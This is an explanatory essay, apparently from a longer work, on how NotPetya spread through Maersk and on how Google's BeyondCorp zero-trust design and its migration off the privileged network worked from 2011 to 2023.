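At Target, people directed the attack from one system to the next over several weeks. NotPetya, which appeared on 27 June 2017, spread between systems automatically. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment. The analysts found no link between the encryption key and the victim, so paying might not have recovered the files. They concluded that the program behaved more like a destructive weapon than ransomware. The US government later attributed NotPetya to the Russian military.

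The NotPetya malware entered companies through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for filing tax returns. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), reports that about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used the program. The attackers broke into the developer's systems by April 2017 and put a backdoor into the program's updates, which customers' machines downloaded automatically. To a firewall, this would have looked like an internal machine contacting a known supplier and receiving a reply. The assumption that the gateway can judge the traffic failed because the malicious code came from the supplier itself.

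Once inside a network, NotPetya spread in two ways. It stole the user's Windows credentials and logged in to other machines with Windows' own administration tools, and it exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched 15 weeks earlier. The first method, which CISA's analysis found more effective in most cases, also worked on patched machines, so a company that had patched nearly all its machines could still lose nearly all of them. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) warned that a single infected machine was enough to affect a network.

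The Danish shipping company Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had M.E.Doc because it filed tax returns in Ukraine. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* reports a 2019 talk by Adam Banks, Maersk's chief technology and information officer. Banks said that the day before the attack, a domain administrator had logged on to the server that ran M.E.Doc, made an inventory of it and logged off. That administrator's credential, which gave rights over every Windows machine in the domain, was the first one that NotPetya stole. Within seven minutes NotPetya had infected 55,000 users' computers and 7,000 servers and, according to Banks, had basically run out of things to infect.

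Maersk's staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network, according to Steinberg and colleagues. By then NotPetya had paralysed 17 of the company's 76 port terminals. Crane operators could not load or unload ships, lorries queued outside, and staff used paper records, WhatsApp and their own Gmail accounts. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that control which users can access which systems, and had set them up to restore one another if some failed. NotPetya wiped all but one, in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline. The office's connection was too slow to send the data, so one employee carried it to Nigeria and another flew with it to Britain. Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days, but the full recovery took nearly two months.

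The published figures disagree. Steinberg and colleagues say that Maersk rebuilt 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Banks spoke of 49,000 destroyed laptops and about 3,500 destroyed servers out of 6,200, but also said that more than 6,200 servers had been infected. Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017), written for investors seven weeks after the attack, is much calmer. It describes an attack contained by the next day, with six of nine businesses operating normally and systems at the other three shut down as a precaution. That is hard to reconcile with Banks's later statement that NotPetya had destroyed about 1,000 of 1,200 applications. In slides presented on the same day as the interim report, Maersk (2017) said that all "recoverable" applications were running again, which suggests that some were not recoverable.

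Maersk first forecast that the attack would cost it $200 million to $300 million. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) put the effect on profitability at $250 million to $300 million. Banks later put lost revenue, a different measure, at $350 million. According to Steinberg and colleagues, some Maersk staff reportedly thought the official estimate was too low. They also list losses of $870 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at the delivery company FedEx and nearly $190 million at the food company Mondelēz, and cite a White House estimate of $10 billion for the whole attack.

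### What better segmentation and patching could have done

A defender of perimeter security could reasonably argue that these intrusions don't discredit the approach, because the companies had implemented it badly. Cheswick and Bellovin had already recommended segmentation, which divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them, in the 1990s.

Ordinary firewall measures might have stopped the theft at Target. A firm barrier between the billing portal and the tills might have kept the thieves from reaching any cards, and a short list of approved destinations for outgoing files might have kept the data from leaving. The Senate committee's staff recommended the second measure and criticised Target for failing to isolate its most sensitive systems.

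Steinberg and colleagues also believe that separate networks would have contained much of the damage at Maersk, whose technology executives had already complained about old operating systems, poor patching and "insufficient network segmentation". CISA advised companies to install the patch, separate their networks and stop ordinary workstations from connecting to one another. Some existing separation may have protected the six Maersk businesses that kept working, but the company did not explain why they escaped.

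Segmentation also works well in the invented example. If the company splits its 200 services into ten closed zones of 20, an intruder in one zone reaches 20 services, which is not much worse than 12. But if an employee's 12 services lie in four zones and the firewall opens all four to the employee's machine, an intruder on that machine reaches 80. The company can write narrower rules, but it then has to maintain them, and AstraZeneca's undocumented rules show how that can fail. InGuardians' *Wiperware disguised as ransomware strikes globally*, a security consultancy's analysis of NotPetya, warns that zones without access controls between them are still one flat network.

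Accounts of Maersk's patching differ. Banks said that the company had patched appropriately against the Windows flaw, but that this had closed only one of NotPetya's routes. Steinberg and colleagues report that some servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. Both could be true, since a company with thousands of servers can keep most of them patched and still run a few obsolete ones. Graham (2018), in *Lessons from nPetya one year later*, argued that there will always be an unpatched system somewhere, so the lesson was to stop leaving administrators' credentials where malware could find them.

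Banks came to a similar view. At an earlier employer in the payments industry, nobody had held permanent administrator rights. Staff applied for them when a task required it and lost them after a limited time. Banks guessed that under this rule NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 of Maersk's machines, less than 1 per cent of the 55,000 it did hit. This guess has no published working behind it, but it is the closest thing to a measurement of blast radius in the public record. Even if every service at Maersk had checked its callers, each would still have accepted a domain administrator. The reduction would have come from giving that account fewer rights, or giving it rights for less time.

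Gavin Ashton, who worked in IT security at Maersk during the attack, ranked the failures in the same order. In a passage quoted by the Polish security site Sekurak, Ashton wrote that segmentation would have slowed the spread and that patching "would absolutely have helped", but that the fundamental risk was the management of privileged access. Ashton had spent two years pushing for controls on privileged access, which may have influenced this ranking.

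Banks and Ashton differed more on how much effort to put into keeping attackers out. Banks thought a company should assume that a hostile state will get in, use its perimeter to stop amateurs and petty criminals, and spend on detecting and disconnecting infected machines automatically. Maersk did this, and when malware related to NotPetya later infected an employee's computer in Russia, it reached no other device. Ashton had less patience with the claim that break-ins are inevitable. Cluley, in *The inside story of the Maersk NotPetya ransomware attack*, quotes Ashton's advice to "Lock the damn door" and complaint that many organisations fail on the basics.

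Before the attack, Maersk's IT staff had planned a security redesign of the company's global network and had a budget for it. According to Steinberg and colleagues, the work never began because it did not count towards the performance targets that determined the IT executives' pay.

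## BeyondCorp: how Google stopped trusting its own network

By the time NotPetya struck Maersk, Google had spent several years rebuilding how its staff reached internal systems, in a project it called BeyondCorp. In a 2013 conference talk, *Enterprise Architecture Beyond the Perimeter*, Monsch and Wagener said the project's purpose was "removing privileges granted solely on the basis of network address". In *BeyondCorp* (2014), Google's first paper on the design, Ward and Beyer advised companies to assume that an internal network is as dangerous as the public internet.

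Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019), in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, summarise the design in three principles. The network someone connects from does not determine which services they can use. Access depends on what Google's systems have recorded about the person and the device. Every request, not only the first, must be authenticated, authorised and encrypted.

Google's own accounts give different dates for the start of BeyondCorp. Saltonstall (2017), in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, gives 2010, as does the trade site SiliconANGLE (2018), which says that Google created BeyondCorp after Operation Aurora. A Google Cloud white paper (2022) gives 2009. Tishbi and colleagues say only that the old model's problems had become clear to Google by 2011, and a biographical note in a 2018 paper implies that one of the lead engineers started on the project in 2011. The 2010 and 2011 dates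 are consistent if Google began planning in 2010, within a year of Aurora, and was building by 2011, but none of these sources defines the start.

Aurora may not have been the main reason either. Tishbi and colleagues do not mention it, and instead cite employees working from hotels and buses, phones on which a VPN was awkward to use, contractors who sat in the office but needed only a few systems, and compromised laptops that regularly came inside the perimeter.

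Almost all the public detail about BeyondCorp comes from Google's employees, and Google has sold products based on the design since 2017. The employees' papers are a good guide to how the system works but weaker evidence of how well it works. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes the internal adoption as a success but gives no figures for it.

### Devices and their certificates

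BeyondCorp gives access to internal applications only to managed devices, which are computers and phones that the company buys and maintains. Google had several hundred thousand of these devices, according to *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (McDonald and Harl, 2019). A device inventory tracks each one from purchase to retirement.

A laptop shows which record is its own by presenting a certificate and using the matching private key, as machines did in Bellovin's distributed firewall. Ideally the key is stored in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to stop an intruder from copying the key to another machine. Phones use an identifier supplied by the operating system or the company's management software, because phone browsers handled certificates badly.

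A valid certificate does not grant access by itself. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Ladenheim and King, 2019) explains that Google first used certificates in the usual way, issuing them only to devices it trusted and letting in any device that had a valid one. Suppose such a certificate lasts a year and the laptop falls behind on its security patches in the second month. The laptop keeps its access for ten more months unless someone revokes the certificate, which cuts it off from everything. Daily renewal would shorten the gap but annoy users. New laptops also could not get a certificate until they met the security requirements, and they needed internal software to meet them.

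In BeyondCorp, the certificate shows which device is connecting, and a separate system decides how far to trust that device, as often as Google likes. Bellovin's scheme needed new certificates with each patch, whereas Google only had to change a database entry. A new or neglected laptop can also use its certificate to reach the servers that install and repair software, because those servers require only that the inventory lists the laptop as a Google device in good standing.

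### Users and single sign-on

A second set of records covers people. Google's user and group databases draw on its personnel system, so they change when someone joins, changes jobs or leaves. This can reduce the excess rights that IBM's interviewee described. If access depends on group membership and the personnel system maintains the groups, an employee who moves from engineering to sales automatically loses the engineers' access. Automatic removal does not help if a group has too much access to begin with.

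Employees log in to all internal applications through one service, called a single sign-on system. It checks a password and a second factor, such as a physical security key, then issues a token that other services accept as proof of the user's identity. The token is short-lived, which limits how long a thief could use it.

### An office network without privileges

Google also changed the network access an employee gets by plugging in a laptop at work. The laptop presents its certificate to the network equipment using a standard called 802.1X, and a server assigns the laptop to a virtual network. A managed device goes onto what Google calls the unprivileged network, which connects to the internet, to a few basic services such as name lookup and time synchronization, and to the systems that configure the laptop. Strict rules control any other traffic between the unprivileged network and the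 rest of Google's network.

An engineer in a Google building therefore reaches internal applications the same way as one in a café, and neither needs a VPN. Google puts devices it doesn't recognise on a guest network or a remediation network with very limited access. The contractor's laptop that carried Blaster into an electricity company would presumably have ended up on one of these.

### The access proxy

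Because the office network no longer gives employees direct access to internal applications, Google built an access proxy, a set of servers on the public internet that receive requests for these applications and forward the ones its rules allow. The applications' names are listed in the public DNS, so anyone can look up codereview.corp.google.com and get the proxy's address, but reaching the application requires an authorized user and device.

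Building the checks into each application would have greatly slowed the launch of new products and changes to existing ones, according to *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016). With a shared proxy, the application's owner writes a short configuration, and Google can change policy in one place and keep a single log of every request. The proxy also took over encryption and spreading traffic between machines, which large websites already used such servers to do.

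The Access Control Engine decides whether to allow a request, and the proxy enforces that decision. Ward and Beyer place the engine inside the proxy, while the 2016 papers describe a shared service that the proxy and other gateways consult. As in a packet filter, the first matching rule determines the outcome, but the rules refer mainly to users, groups and devices.

Google applies global access rules first, such as one that bars devices at a low level of trust from submitting source code. Rules for particular applications come next, such as one that admits a named group of vendors to one web application. This order lets Google revoke a user's access in an emergency by adding the user to a special group. An early global rule denies that group everything, whatever the later rules would have allowed. When a flaw was discovered in plug-ins shipped with the Chrome browser, Google wrote a rule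 that sent outdated browsers to a page of update instructions, and the rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes.

After approving a request, the proxy removes the user's login credential and passes the request to the application. Otherwise the application could send the credential back through the proxy and act as the user elsewhere. The proxy and the application also authenticate each other over an encrypted connection, so an intruder on another internal machine cannot forge a request that appears to have the proxy's approval.

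The proxy handles broad rules better than narrow ones. It can keep vendors out of an application and apply different rules to different web addresses within one, but it may not be able to determine whether a particular employee may edit a particular document, so Google leaves those decisions to the application. The proxy can also send the application the device's trust level, which the application can use to show less detail on a less trusted device.

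Some traffic did not use web protocols, so Google tunnelled it inside web connections to pass it through the proxy. Remote desktop sessions, in which an employee controls a distant computer, could not tolerate the delay this added. The proxy checked these sessions only when they started, an exception to the principle of checking every request, so it would not detect a laptop that became untrustworthy partway through.

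### Trust tiers

A program called the Trust Inferer analyses each device's record and assigns the device a trust tier. Each application or other resource has a minimum tier. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, state the rule that the device's tier must equal or exceed the resource's. The user and any other policy conditions must pass as well, so the full test is:

access = (device tier ≥ resource tier) AND (user conditions met) AND (other policy conditions met)

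By 2019 most of Google's devices fell into one of three tiers, called Untrusted, Basic Access and Highly-Privileged Access. Suppose the code review application requires Highly-Privileged Access. A laptop in the Basic Access tier is refused, however senior its user is. A laptop in the Highly-Privileged Access tier meets the device requirement, but its user must also be in the right group.

Security and systems engineers write the rules that define each tier. To reach Basic Access, a device might need an approved version of its operating system. To reach the highest tier, it might also need an encrypted disk, the latest security patches and working management software. The requirements vary by type of device, such as Windows laptops and Android phones. Employees can choose a tier that suits their work, and those who want more control over their laptops can accept less access.

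Google started with four tiers, including a middle one that let an application offer some functions to moderately trusted devices and reserve the sensitive ones for the most trusted. Ladenheim and King report that Google removed this tier because employees could not work out which tier they needed to do their jobs.

Higher tiers also take more work to maintain. Osborn and colleagues explain that the more sensitive the data a device can reach, the more often Google checks that its user is present, and the sooner its credentials expire. They recommended giving each device the lowest tier that met its needs. But *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Gonçalves and O'Malley, 2019) reports that Google's internal services by then required the highest tier by default, and that an owner who wanted to admit riskier devices had to work out a solution with security engineers. This suggests that the finer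 distinctions between tiers were less useful in practice than the 2016 paper had implied.

### One request, from laptop to application

Ward and Beyer illustrate the design with codereview.corp.google.com, where engineers comment on, change and submit source code. They first describe it as open to engineers on any managed device, but its owner then sets a stricter rule that requires both the engineer and the device to have the highest trust level.

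Suppose an engineer in a café opens the site on a Google laptop:

1. The laptop looks up the site's name, gets the access proxy's address and connects. It presents its certificate and proves that it has the private key.
2. The proxy finds no token identifying the user, so it sends the browser to the single sign-on system.
3. The engineer enters a password and provides the second factor. The sign-on system issues a token and sends the browser back to the proxy.
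4. The proxy now has a certificate that identifies the device and a token that identifies the user.
5. The Access Control Engine makes four checks:
   - a. The user belongs to the engineering group.
   - b. The user's trust level is high enough.
   - c. The device is a managed device in good standing.
   - d. The device's trust level is high enough.
6. If all four checks pass, the proxy forwards the request to a server running the application. If any of them fails, the proxy denies the request.

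When the engineer opens another file, the engine repeats the checks in step 5, but the engineer does not have to log in again while the token is valid. The sequence is the same in a Google office once the laptop has joined the unprivileged network.

Now suppose the laptop is missing a critical security patch. Its certificate is still valid, and the engineer can still log in. Checks a and b pass because nothing about the engineer has changed. The request fails at check c if Google no longer considers the laptop in good standing, or otherwise at check d, because the Trust Inferer has lowered the laptop's tier. The proxy shows a page linking to repair instructions, and the laptop can still reach the services it needs to install the patch. If the laptop is in the office, Google may also have moved it to a quarantine network. The VPN that apparently let the Nachi worm into Bourbeau's company had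 no equivalent check.

If the missing patches are not critical, the Trust Inferer can put the laptop in an intermediate tier that still allows access to some business applications. Google can also allow a grace period before reducing access.

If the certificate has expired, the request fails earlier. In the office, the laptop cannot join the unprivileged network and goes to the remediation network instead. In the café, it can still connect to the proxy, but it fails checks c and d because it cannot prove which device it is. Google set the proxy to accept the connection and return a readable page explaining the denial, because refusing the connection would make the browser show an obscure error message.

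The last case is a salesperson with a fully patched laptop and a valid certificate. The login works because the salesperson is an employee, but the request fails at check a. The salesperson can still use every application that admits sales staff on that kind of device.

A thief with only the engineer's password would fail at step 3, which also requires the second factor. Even with both factors, the thief would need a managed device in the highest tier.

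### How the inventory merges its records

Two of the four checks depend on the device's record, and no single system at Google held all the information a record needed. Some of it is prescribed, meaning that staff enter it by hand, such as the name of the person a laptop belongs to. The rest is observed, meaning that software reports it, such as the operating system version or the result of the last security scan. Osborn and colleagues describe a Device Inventory Service that combined data from over 15 sources in 2016. It took in about three million changes a day and had accumulated over 80 terabytes of data.

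The service first converts everything into a common format. It then has to work out which reports describe the same device, which is difficult because the sources identify devices in different ways:

| Source | What it uses to identify a laptop |
|---|---|
| Asset management system | asset number and device serial number |
| Store of disk-encryption keys | serial number of the hard drive |
| Certificate authority | fingerprint of the certificate |
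| Table of network addresses | hardware address of the network card |

These four entries share no identifier, so at first the service may hold four partial records for one laptop. When a reporting program on the laptop later sends several of the identifiers together, the service can tell that the records belong to the same device, and it merges them. The Trust Inferer then evaluates the merged record and assigns a tier.

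Sources can also contradict each other. The service compares them to find conflicts instead of accepting one source as the truth, and it can require all sources to agree before it assigns a high tier. A laptop with contradictory records may therefore lose access until someone resolves the conflict.

Repairs cause many of the conflicts. If a technician moves a part from one laptop to another, a single record may describe both, and someone may have to inspect the machines' labels and serial numbers to tell the two apart. McDonald and Harl add that the number printed on a device sometimes differs from the one stored inside it. Serial numbers are not always unique either, especially on virtual desktops, where users may choose their own.

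Google identified each device by its certificate. If a device's certificate changes, the service treats it as a different device, even if everything else is the same. If the same certificate appears on a second machine, the service detects that the other identifiers do not match and lowers the trust tiers. Copying a certificate is therefore not enough to impersonate a laptop, and the original laptop may lose access too.

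### Why Google computes trust in advance

The Trust Inferer assesses devices before anyone requests access. It reassesses a device when the device's record changes or an expected report does not arrive. The proxy and the other gateways receive the result, so they do not have to examine dozens of facts about a laptop each time its user clicks a link. They all use the same data, so a laptop should not pass at one gateway and fail at another because one has older information.

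Computing trust in advance also lets Google act on devices that are switched off. When researchers disclosed Stagefright, a group of flaws in Android, Google blocked the phones that might be affected before they made another request. Engineers can test a new rule on a small share of devices first. They also track how many employees it would affect before they enforce it, according to Ladenheim and King.

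The Access Control Engine has to check some facts when a request arrives because the Trust Inferer cannot determine them in advance. These include whether the user provides the second factor and whether the request comes from a block of internet addresses that Google associates with attackers. BeyondCorp therefore still uses location as evidence. An unfamiliar location can lower the trust in a user, and an application's rules can restrict access by location, but connecting from a Google office does not by itself give anyone access to an application.

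A tier computed in advance can also be out of date. Osborn and colleagues say that a change usually reached the gateways in less than a second, and that this delay had not caused problems. That figure covers only the last stage of an update. Some sources could not send changes themselves, so the inventory had to poll them at intervals, and their changes could take several minutes to register. If a scanner polled this way found a dangerous flaw in a laptop, the laptop could keep its old tier during those minutes.

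### What the design still relies on

BeyondCorp stops relying on the internal network, but it depends heavily on the systems that replaced it, most clearly the device inventory. If Google suspects that someone has stolen a laptop's private key, it lowers the laptop's tier in the inventory rather than publishing a list of revoked certificates. Cittadini and colleagues argue that this protects Google even if it loses control of the key that signs all its certificates, because a forged certificate would not match any trusted device in the inventory. By the same reasoning, an attacker who could alter the inventory could make an untrustworthy device look trustworthy.

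Ordinary errors are more likely. Tishbi and colleagues warn that bad data can leave systems more vulnerable, but most of the problems Google's engineers describe are wrongful denials. In a fleet of several hundred thousand devices, an error affecting one in a thousand would lock out several hundred. A faulty trust rule could lock out many more at once. Google checked its whole inventory before introducing BeyondCorp and now refuses to install an operating system on a new device until its record is correct. It also keeps fictitious devices in the live system and checks that each still gets the correct tier.

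The sign-on system is just as important, because the Access Control Engine takes the user's identity from the token. An attacker who could issue valid tokens could pose as any employee, but would still need a suitable device for most applications. The proxy is similarly important, because applications accept the user and device information it sends them.

If these systems fail, employees lose access to their applications, and the people who could repair the fault may be locked out too. Google therefore keeps local copies of the data the proxy needs and can repair the proxy without going through it. A very small group of maintainers can restore the inventory to an earlier state by replaying a log of changes. Gonçalves and O'Malley say that some privileged networks will probably always be needed to run the network itself and provide emergency access. They also note that traffic between servers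 in Google's data centres does not necessarily rely on BeyondCorp. The design mainly governs how employees reach applications, so an intruder who had taken over one server might not face these checks when moving to another.

The design also makes assumptions about the user and the laptop. Valente and Zalewski (2026) write in *Beyond Zero* that BeyondCorp assumed human users acting at human speed. They consider this assumption insufficient now that AI agents also request access.

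An intruder who controls an engineer's laptop is a more familiar problem. The security chip may prevent the intruder from copying the private key, but software on the laptop can still use it. If the engineer has logged in and the intruder exploited a flaw that has no patch yet, every check can pass, because the certificate is genuine, the token belongs to a real engineer, and the inventory lists the laptop as up to date. The intruder can then reach whatever the engineer can from that laptop. That should be much less than an open internal network would offer, but it may include the company's source code.

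King, Janosko and colleagues (2018) accept this in *BeyondCorp* and call the devices in Google's fleet "the new perimeter". They recommend letting devices run only approved software, removing administrator rights by default and sending activity logs to a central system that an intruder on the device cannot alter. Google's incident response team can also withdraw trust from any device behaving maliciously, which blocks its later requests, but the team has to detect the intrusion first.

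## How Google moved its staff off the privileged network, 2011 to 2023

When Google began to rethink internal access around 2011, its office computers were on a privileged network that let them connect directly to internal servers. Under BeyondCorp, they would move to the unprivileged network and reach most applications only through the access proxy. Any program that needed a direct connection would stop working when its user's computer moved, so Google had to find those programs first.

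*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google considered tightening the privileged network gradually, by blocking direct access to applications and servers one at a time. It rejected this as hard to coordinate across the network equipment and too likely to interrupt people's work. Instead, it built the unprivileged network with its final rules and moved computers onto it in stages, so that a mistake would affect only the computers already moved.

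The 802.1X system, which assigns each device to a network, took years to install. Google first set it to reproduce the existing assignments and checked its decisions against them before relying on it. Google also had to work out which devices it owned. According to iTnews' *Google's plan to kill the corporate network*, a report on Monsch and Wagener's 2013 talk, this troubled Monsch for two years.

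### Qualifying each application

Ward and Beyer describe three phases that every application went through:

1. Staff reached it directly from the privileged network, or through a VPN from outside.
2. Staff on the privileged network still reached it directly, but everyone else went through the access proxy.
3. Everyone went through the proxy.

In the second phase, Google's internal name servers gave out each application's own address, while the public ones gave out the proxy's. Staff on the privileged network could therefore keep working while engineers fixed a misconfigured proxy. Google also compared the list of finished applications with what people in each job used, so it could start with groups whose applications were ready.

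As more applications became available through the proxy, Google cut back the VPN. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes an automatic check on everyone who had VPN access. If a user went 45 days without using the VPN for anything the proxy could not handle, Google sent a warning and withdrew access 30 days later. Many new employees had asked for VPN access anyway, because they had needed it in earlier jobs. Escobedo and colleagues expected Google would eventually be able to shut down the VPN.

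### Measuring traffic before blocking it

Google sampled traffic from every switch in the company, because asking application owners what they ran would have missed anything they had forgotten. It then compared the traffic with the rules of the unprivileged network. The comparison produced a ranked list of traffic that would fail, which engineers could trace to particular programs, users or devices. Osborn and colleagues report that the analysis found supposedly decommissioned services still running.

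A sample can miss rare connections, so Google also installed a monitor on users' devices to check all their traffic against the same rules. In logging mode, the monitor recorded forbidden traffic but let it through. In enforcement mode, it blocked the traffic, as the unprivileged network would. If the blocking stopped users from working, they could switch the monitor back to logging mode themselves, which was much quicker than moving a computer to another network. Google still did the final enforcement in its network equipment, where neither a user nor an intruder on the device could turn it off.

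Ward and Beyer give the thresholds for each stage. Eligible traffic is traffic that the unprivileged network would allow.

| Stage | Requirement | What it protected against |
|---|---|---|
| Select a device as a candidate | Over 99.9% eligible traffic for 30 consecutive days in logging mode | Moving someone who still relied on direct connections |
| Turn on enforcement | Over 99.99% eligible traffic for that period | Blocking work that the logs already showed would fail |
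| Assign the device to the unprivileged network | 30 days of successful enforcement | Missing a task that was rare but essential |

Ward and Beyer do not say whether the percentages refer to packets, bytes or connections. Suppose they refer to connections, and a finance employee's laptop makes 200,000 in a month. If 150 go directly to an old file server, 99.925 per cent of the traffic is eligible. The laptop becomes a candidate, but Google does not yet turn on enforcement. The employee's team then moves its files to a web service, and the following month only five connections are ineligible. The eligible share rises to 99.9975 per cent, and the laptop passes the second threshold.

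Two of those five connections might come from a program that pays suppliers at the end of the month. The percentage measures how much traffic would fail, not how important it is, so the last hundredth of a per cent can include a critical program. In enforcement mode, the payment program fails, the employee switches back to logging and makes the payments, and Google learns about the problem before the laptop moves. A 30-day trial should catch monthly tasks, but it could easily miss an annual one.

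Staff who used a program that Google already knew was incompatible could register for a temporary exemption, with approval. When the program was ready, they became eligible for the move again.

### Moving everyone by default

Most of Google's heavily used applications ran in a browser, and once these were behind the proxy, the automatic process moved over half of the company's devices within a year. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s cloud shift will pave the way for others* (2015), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that more than 90 per cent of Google's corporate applications had already moved to the cloud. That figure does not show how many employees still needed the remaining applications.

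However, the cautious process put every new computer on the privileged network until the monitor had enough data. It also did not stop staff who were still there from adopting or building more incompatible programs, so Google might have kept fixing old dependencies while new ones appeared. After dealing with the most common problems, Google reversed the default and moved all devices, site by site, except those whose users' jobs required an application it had not yet fixed.

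BeyondCorp at first accounted for 0.8 per cent of the issues that Google's technical support handled, and later for 0.3 per cent. Peck and colleagues also say that it caused 30 per cent fewer support issues than similar changes at Google. These figures suggest that the migration did not disrupt most people's work, but they don't measure security. They also make the migration look somewhat smoother than it was, because many of the employees most likely to have trouble had exceptions and had not moved.

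### The programs that would not move

In 2014, Ward and Beyer expected a "long tail" of difficult cases. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) describes what those cases turned out to be. According to the abstract on Google's research site, they were the last 20 per cent of the migration and took disproportionate effort.

Some programs used web protocols but could not easily present a device certificate to the proxy. Others needed direct connections to many servers over other protocols, or accepted users only from a fixed list of network addresses. A detour through a distant proxy could also make a program too slow to use. Peck and colleagues had already encountered design software that depended on NFS, the file-sharing system that Wack and Carnahan had criticised in 1994 for trusting a machine's address. Some of the remaining work was critical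 to the business, including financial operations and physical security.

Google's workforce was too large for it to review exceptions by hand, so full-time employees could grant themselves one by choosing from a list of tasks known to be incompatible. Temporary workers and vendors applied through a manager. An exception put the user's computer back on the privileged network. Support teams could also request new categories of exception, and the resulting groups ranged from dozens to thousands of users.

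Google made a further set of exceptions in the unprivileged network itself, which applied to every user. Its rules let any company device connect directly to:

- printers
- other machines over SSH, an encrypted remote-login protocol, for work that moved a lot of data
- the chat servers that engineers used to coordinate during emergencies

Peck and colleagues had said Google would open such gaps only for services with a concrete plan to replace them. But the gaps lasted much longer than Google expected. So many people used them that it was often hard to find one executive responsible for closing them.

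Moving most staff also made the rest of the work harder to fund, because management support then declined. Google switched off the analysis that had identified incompatible programs. The number of users with exceptions grew, and the BeyondCorp team understood their needs less and less. In 2019, Tishbi and colleagues advised other companies to win executive support early and keep it, and said that Google regularly renewed its own. Their account contains no sign of a decline. Gonçalves and colleagues do not date it, so support may have recovered by 2019 or fallen afterwards.

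The rules for exceptions also seem to have weakened. Osborn and colleagues wrote in 2016 that each exception had an owner and an expiry date that software enforced. In 2023, Gonçalves and colleagues listed expiry dates among the lessons Google had learned. Either the earlier rule had never covered the exceptions that users granted themselves, or it had lapsed.

### Dependence on ambient privilege

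Ambient privilege is access that comes from a position, such as being on a particular network, rather than from a specific grant. Gonçalves and colleagues draw this lesson from the long tail: "When ambient privilege exists, expect systems and users to become dependent on it."

Google's staff also used applications that the company did not officially support. Some had many users, and they "accidentally worked" only because the privileged network gave such broad access. Suppose a team installs such a program on its office computers and connects it to a server in another department. The connection works, so nobody asks for permission, and Google has no record that the team needs it. Years later, the program may be essential to the team's work, and Google discovers this only by watching the traffic or blocking the connection.

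If the network had refused the connection at the start, the team would have had to request access or choose another program. Either way, someone would have made a decision while it was still easy to change. This also explains why removing ambient privilege gets harder the longer a company waits, and why hoping teams would eventually update their own systems did not work at Google.

The long tail probably grew partly for reasons other than ambient privilege. Employees could give themselves exceptions, and for a time nobody put much effort into ending them. But these reasons cannot explain the unsupported applications, which came to depend on the network before anyone needed an exception.

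### Why the VPN came back

The privileged network existed only in Google's offices, which closed in 2020 because of the pandemic. Some employees with exceptions could control an office computer from home, but others had no suitable equipment. The VPN was already available worldwide and gave a laptop the kind of network access the old programs needed. During 2020 and 2021, many support teams worked with Google's security staff to adapt the VPN's rules to their programs.

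At the same time, Google was promoting an alternative to VPNs. In April 2020, *Keep your teams working safely with BeyondCorp Remote Access* (Potti and Srinivas, 2020) offered other companies a service based on Google's own design. Help Net Security's *Google unveils secure remote access service to unburden enterprise VPNs* quotes Google's promise of access to "internal web apps". Google's own difficult cases were mostly programs that the web proxy could not handle, so its use of a VPN did not contradict the promise, but it did show that the promise covered only part of what a large company runs.

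The VPN also helped end exceptions. Google withdrew users' access to the privileged network and required them to keep using the VPN even after they returned to the office. The VPN still granted access partly based on a user's network connection, and its rules were coarse. But each type of traffic it allowed had a known owner, and new programs could no longer come to depend on the office network unnoticed.

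Google developed a microsegmented VPN as the longer-term replacement. It connects each user only to a list of systems set in advance for that user, and only if BeyondCorp's access rules allow it. For example, an employee who maintains the door locks in Google's buildings could connect to the lock controllers, while an ordinary VPN might also let the employee's laptop reach hundreds of unrelated servers.

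The difference is partly in configuration, since the VPN at Bourbeau's company could also have limited users to particular hosts. Google made narrow access the default and tied it to the same decisions that govern its web applications. Gonçalves and colleagues still prefer web applications behind the proxy, which can inspect requests in more detail. They warn that a company using VPN-like networks may end up trusting the new network instead of the old one.

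Google replaced the three general exceptions separately. It moved printing to a cloud service and SSH connections to a dedicated proxy. It moved the emergency chat servers to its production data centres, where staff could reach them through the access proxy from trusted machines. Google had to check that this setup would still work under its disaster plans, because engineers would need the chat most when other systems had failed.

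Google moved the remaining users gradually and announced the dates months ahead. Anyone whose work broke could opt out for a limited time but had to describe the program involved, so the team learned things from each opt-out that it had not learned from the earlier exceptions.

### What Google had achieved by 2023

Gonçalves and colleagues report that Google had moved its employees off the privileged network by June 2023, about twelve years after it began. Some specialised work still relied on the ordinary VPN, and Google intended to move that work to something better. They do not say how many people or programs still used the VPN. Valente and Zalewski called the design "legacy" when they presented its successor in 2026, but neither they nor Adkins and Ramamoorthy say whether any work still relies on the VPN.

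This account, like most of what is public about BeyondCorp, comes from Google. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024), which examined a breach at Microsoft, credits Google with a comprehensive security overhaul that included zero trust networks, but its source is a meeting with Google. The 2023 paper is more convincing than most company accounts because it reports lost funding, exceptions that lasted too long and a return to the VPN, problems Google had little to gain by inventing.

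It is less clear how far other organisations could do the same. Osborn and colleagues thought that others could adopt BeyondCorp's principles and processes. But Google could write its own traffic monitor, certificate system and microsegmented VPN, and had specialist engineers to maintain them. It also started from an unusually good position. Peck and colleagues say that few companies shared its preference for browser-based applications, and Gonçalves and O'Malley say that most of its internal services were already in an inventory and on standard central systems. Moving one of these services often required only a change to its name-server entry. A company like AstraZeneca, with its undocumented firewall rules, would first have to find out what its network was used for.

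## Zero trust as a public standard, 2010 to 2026

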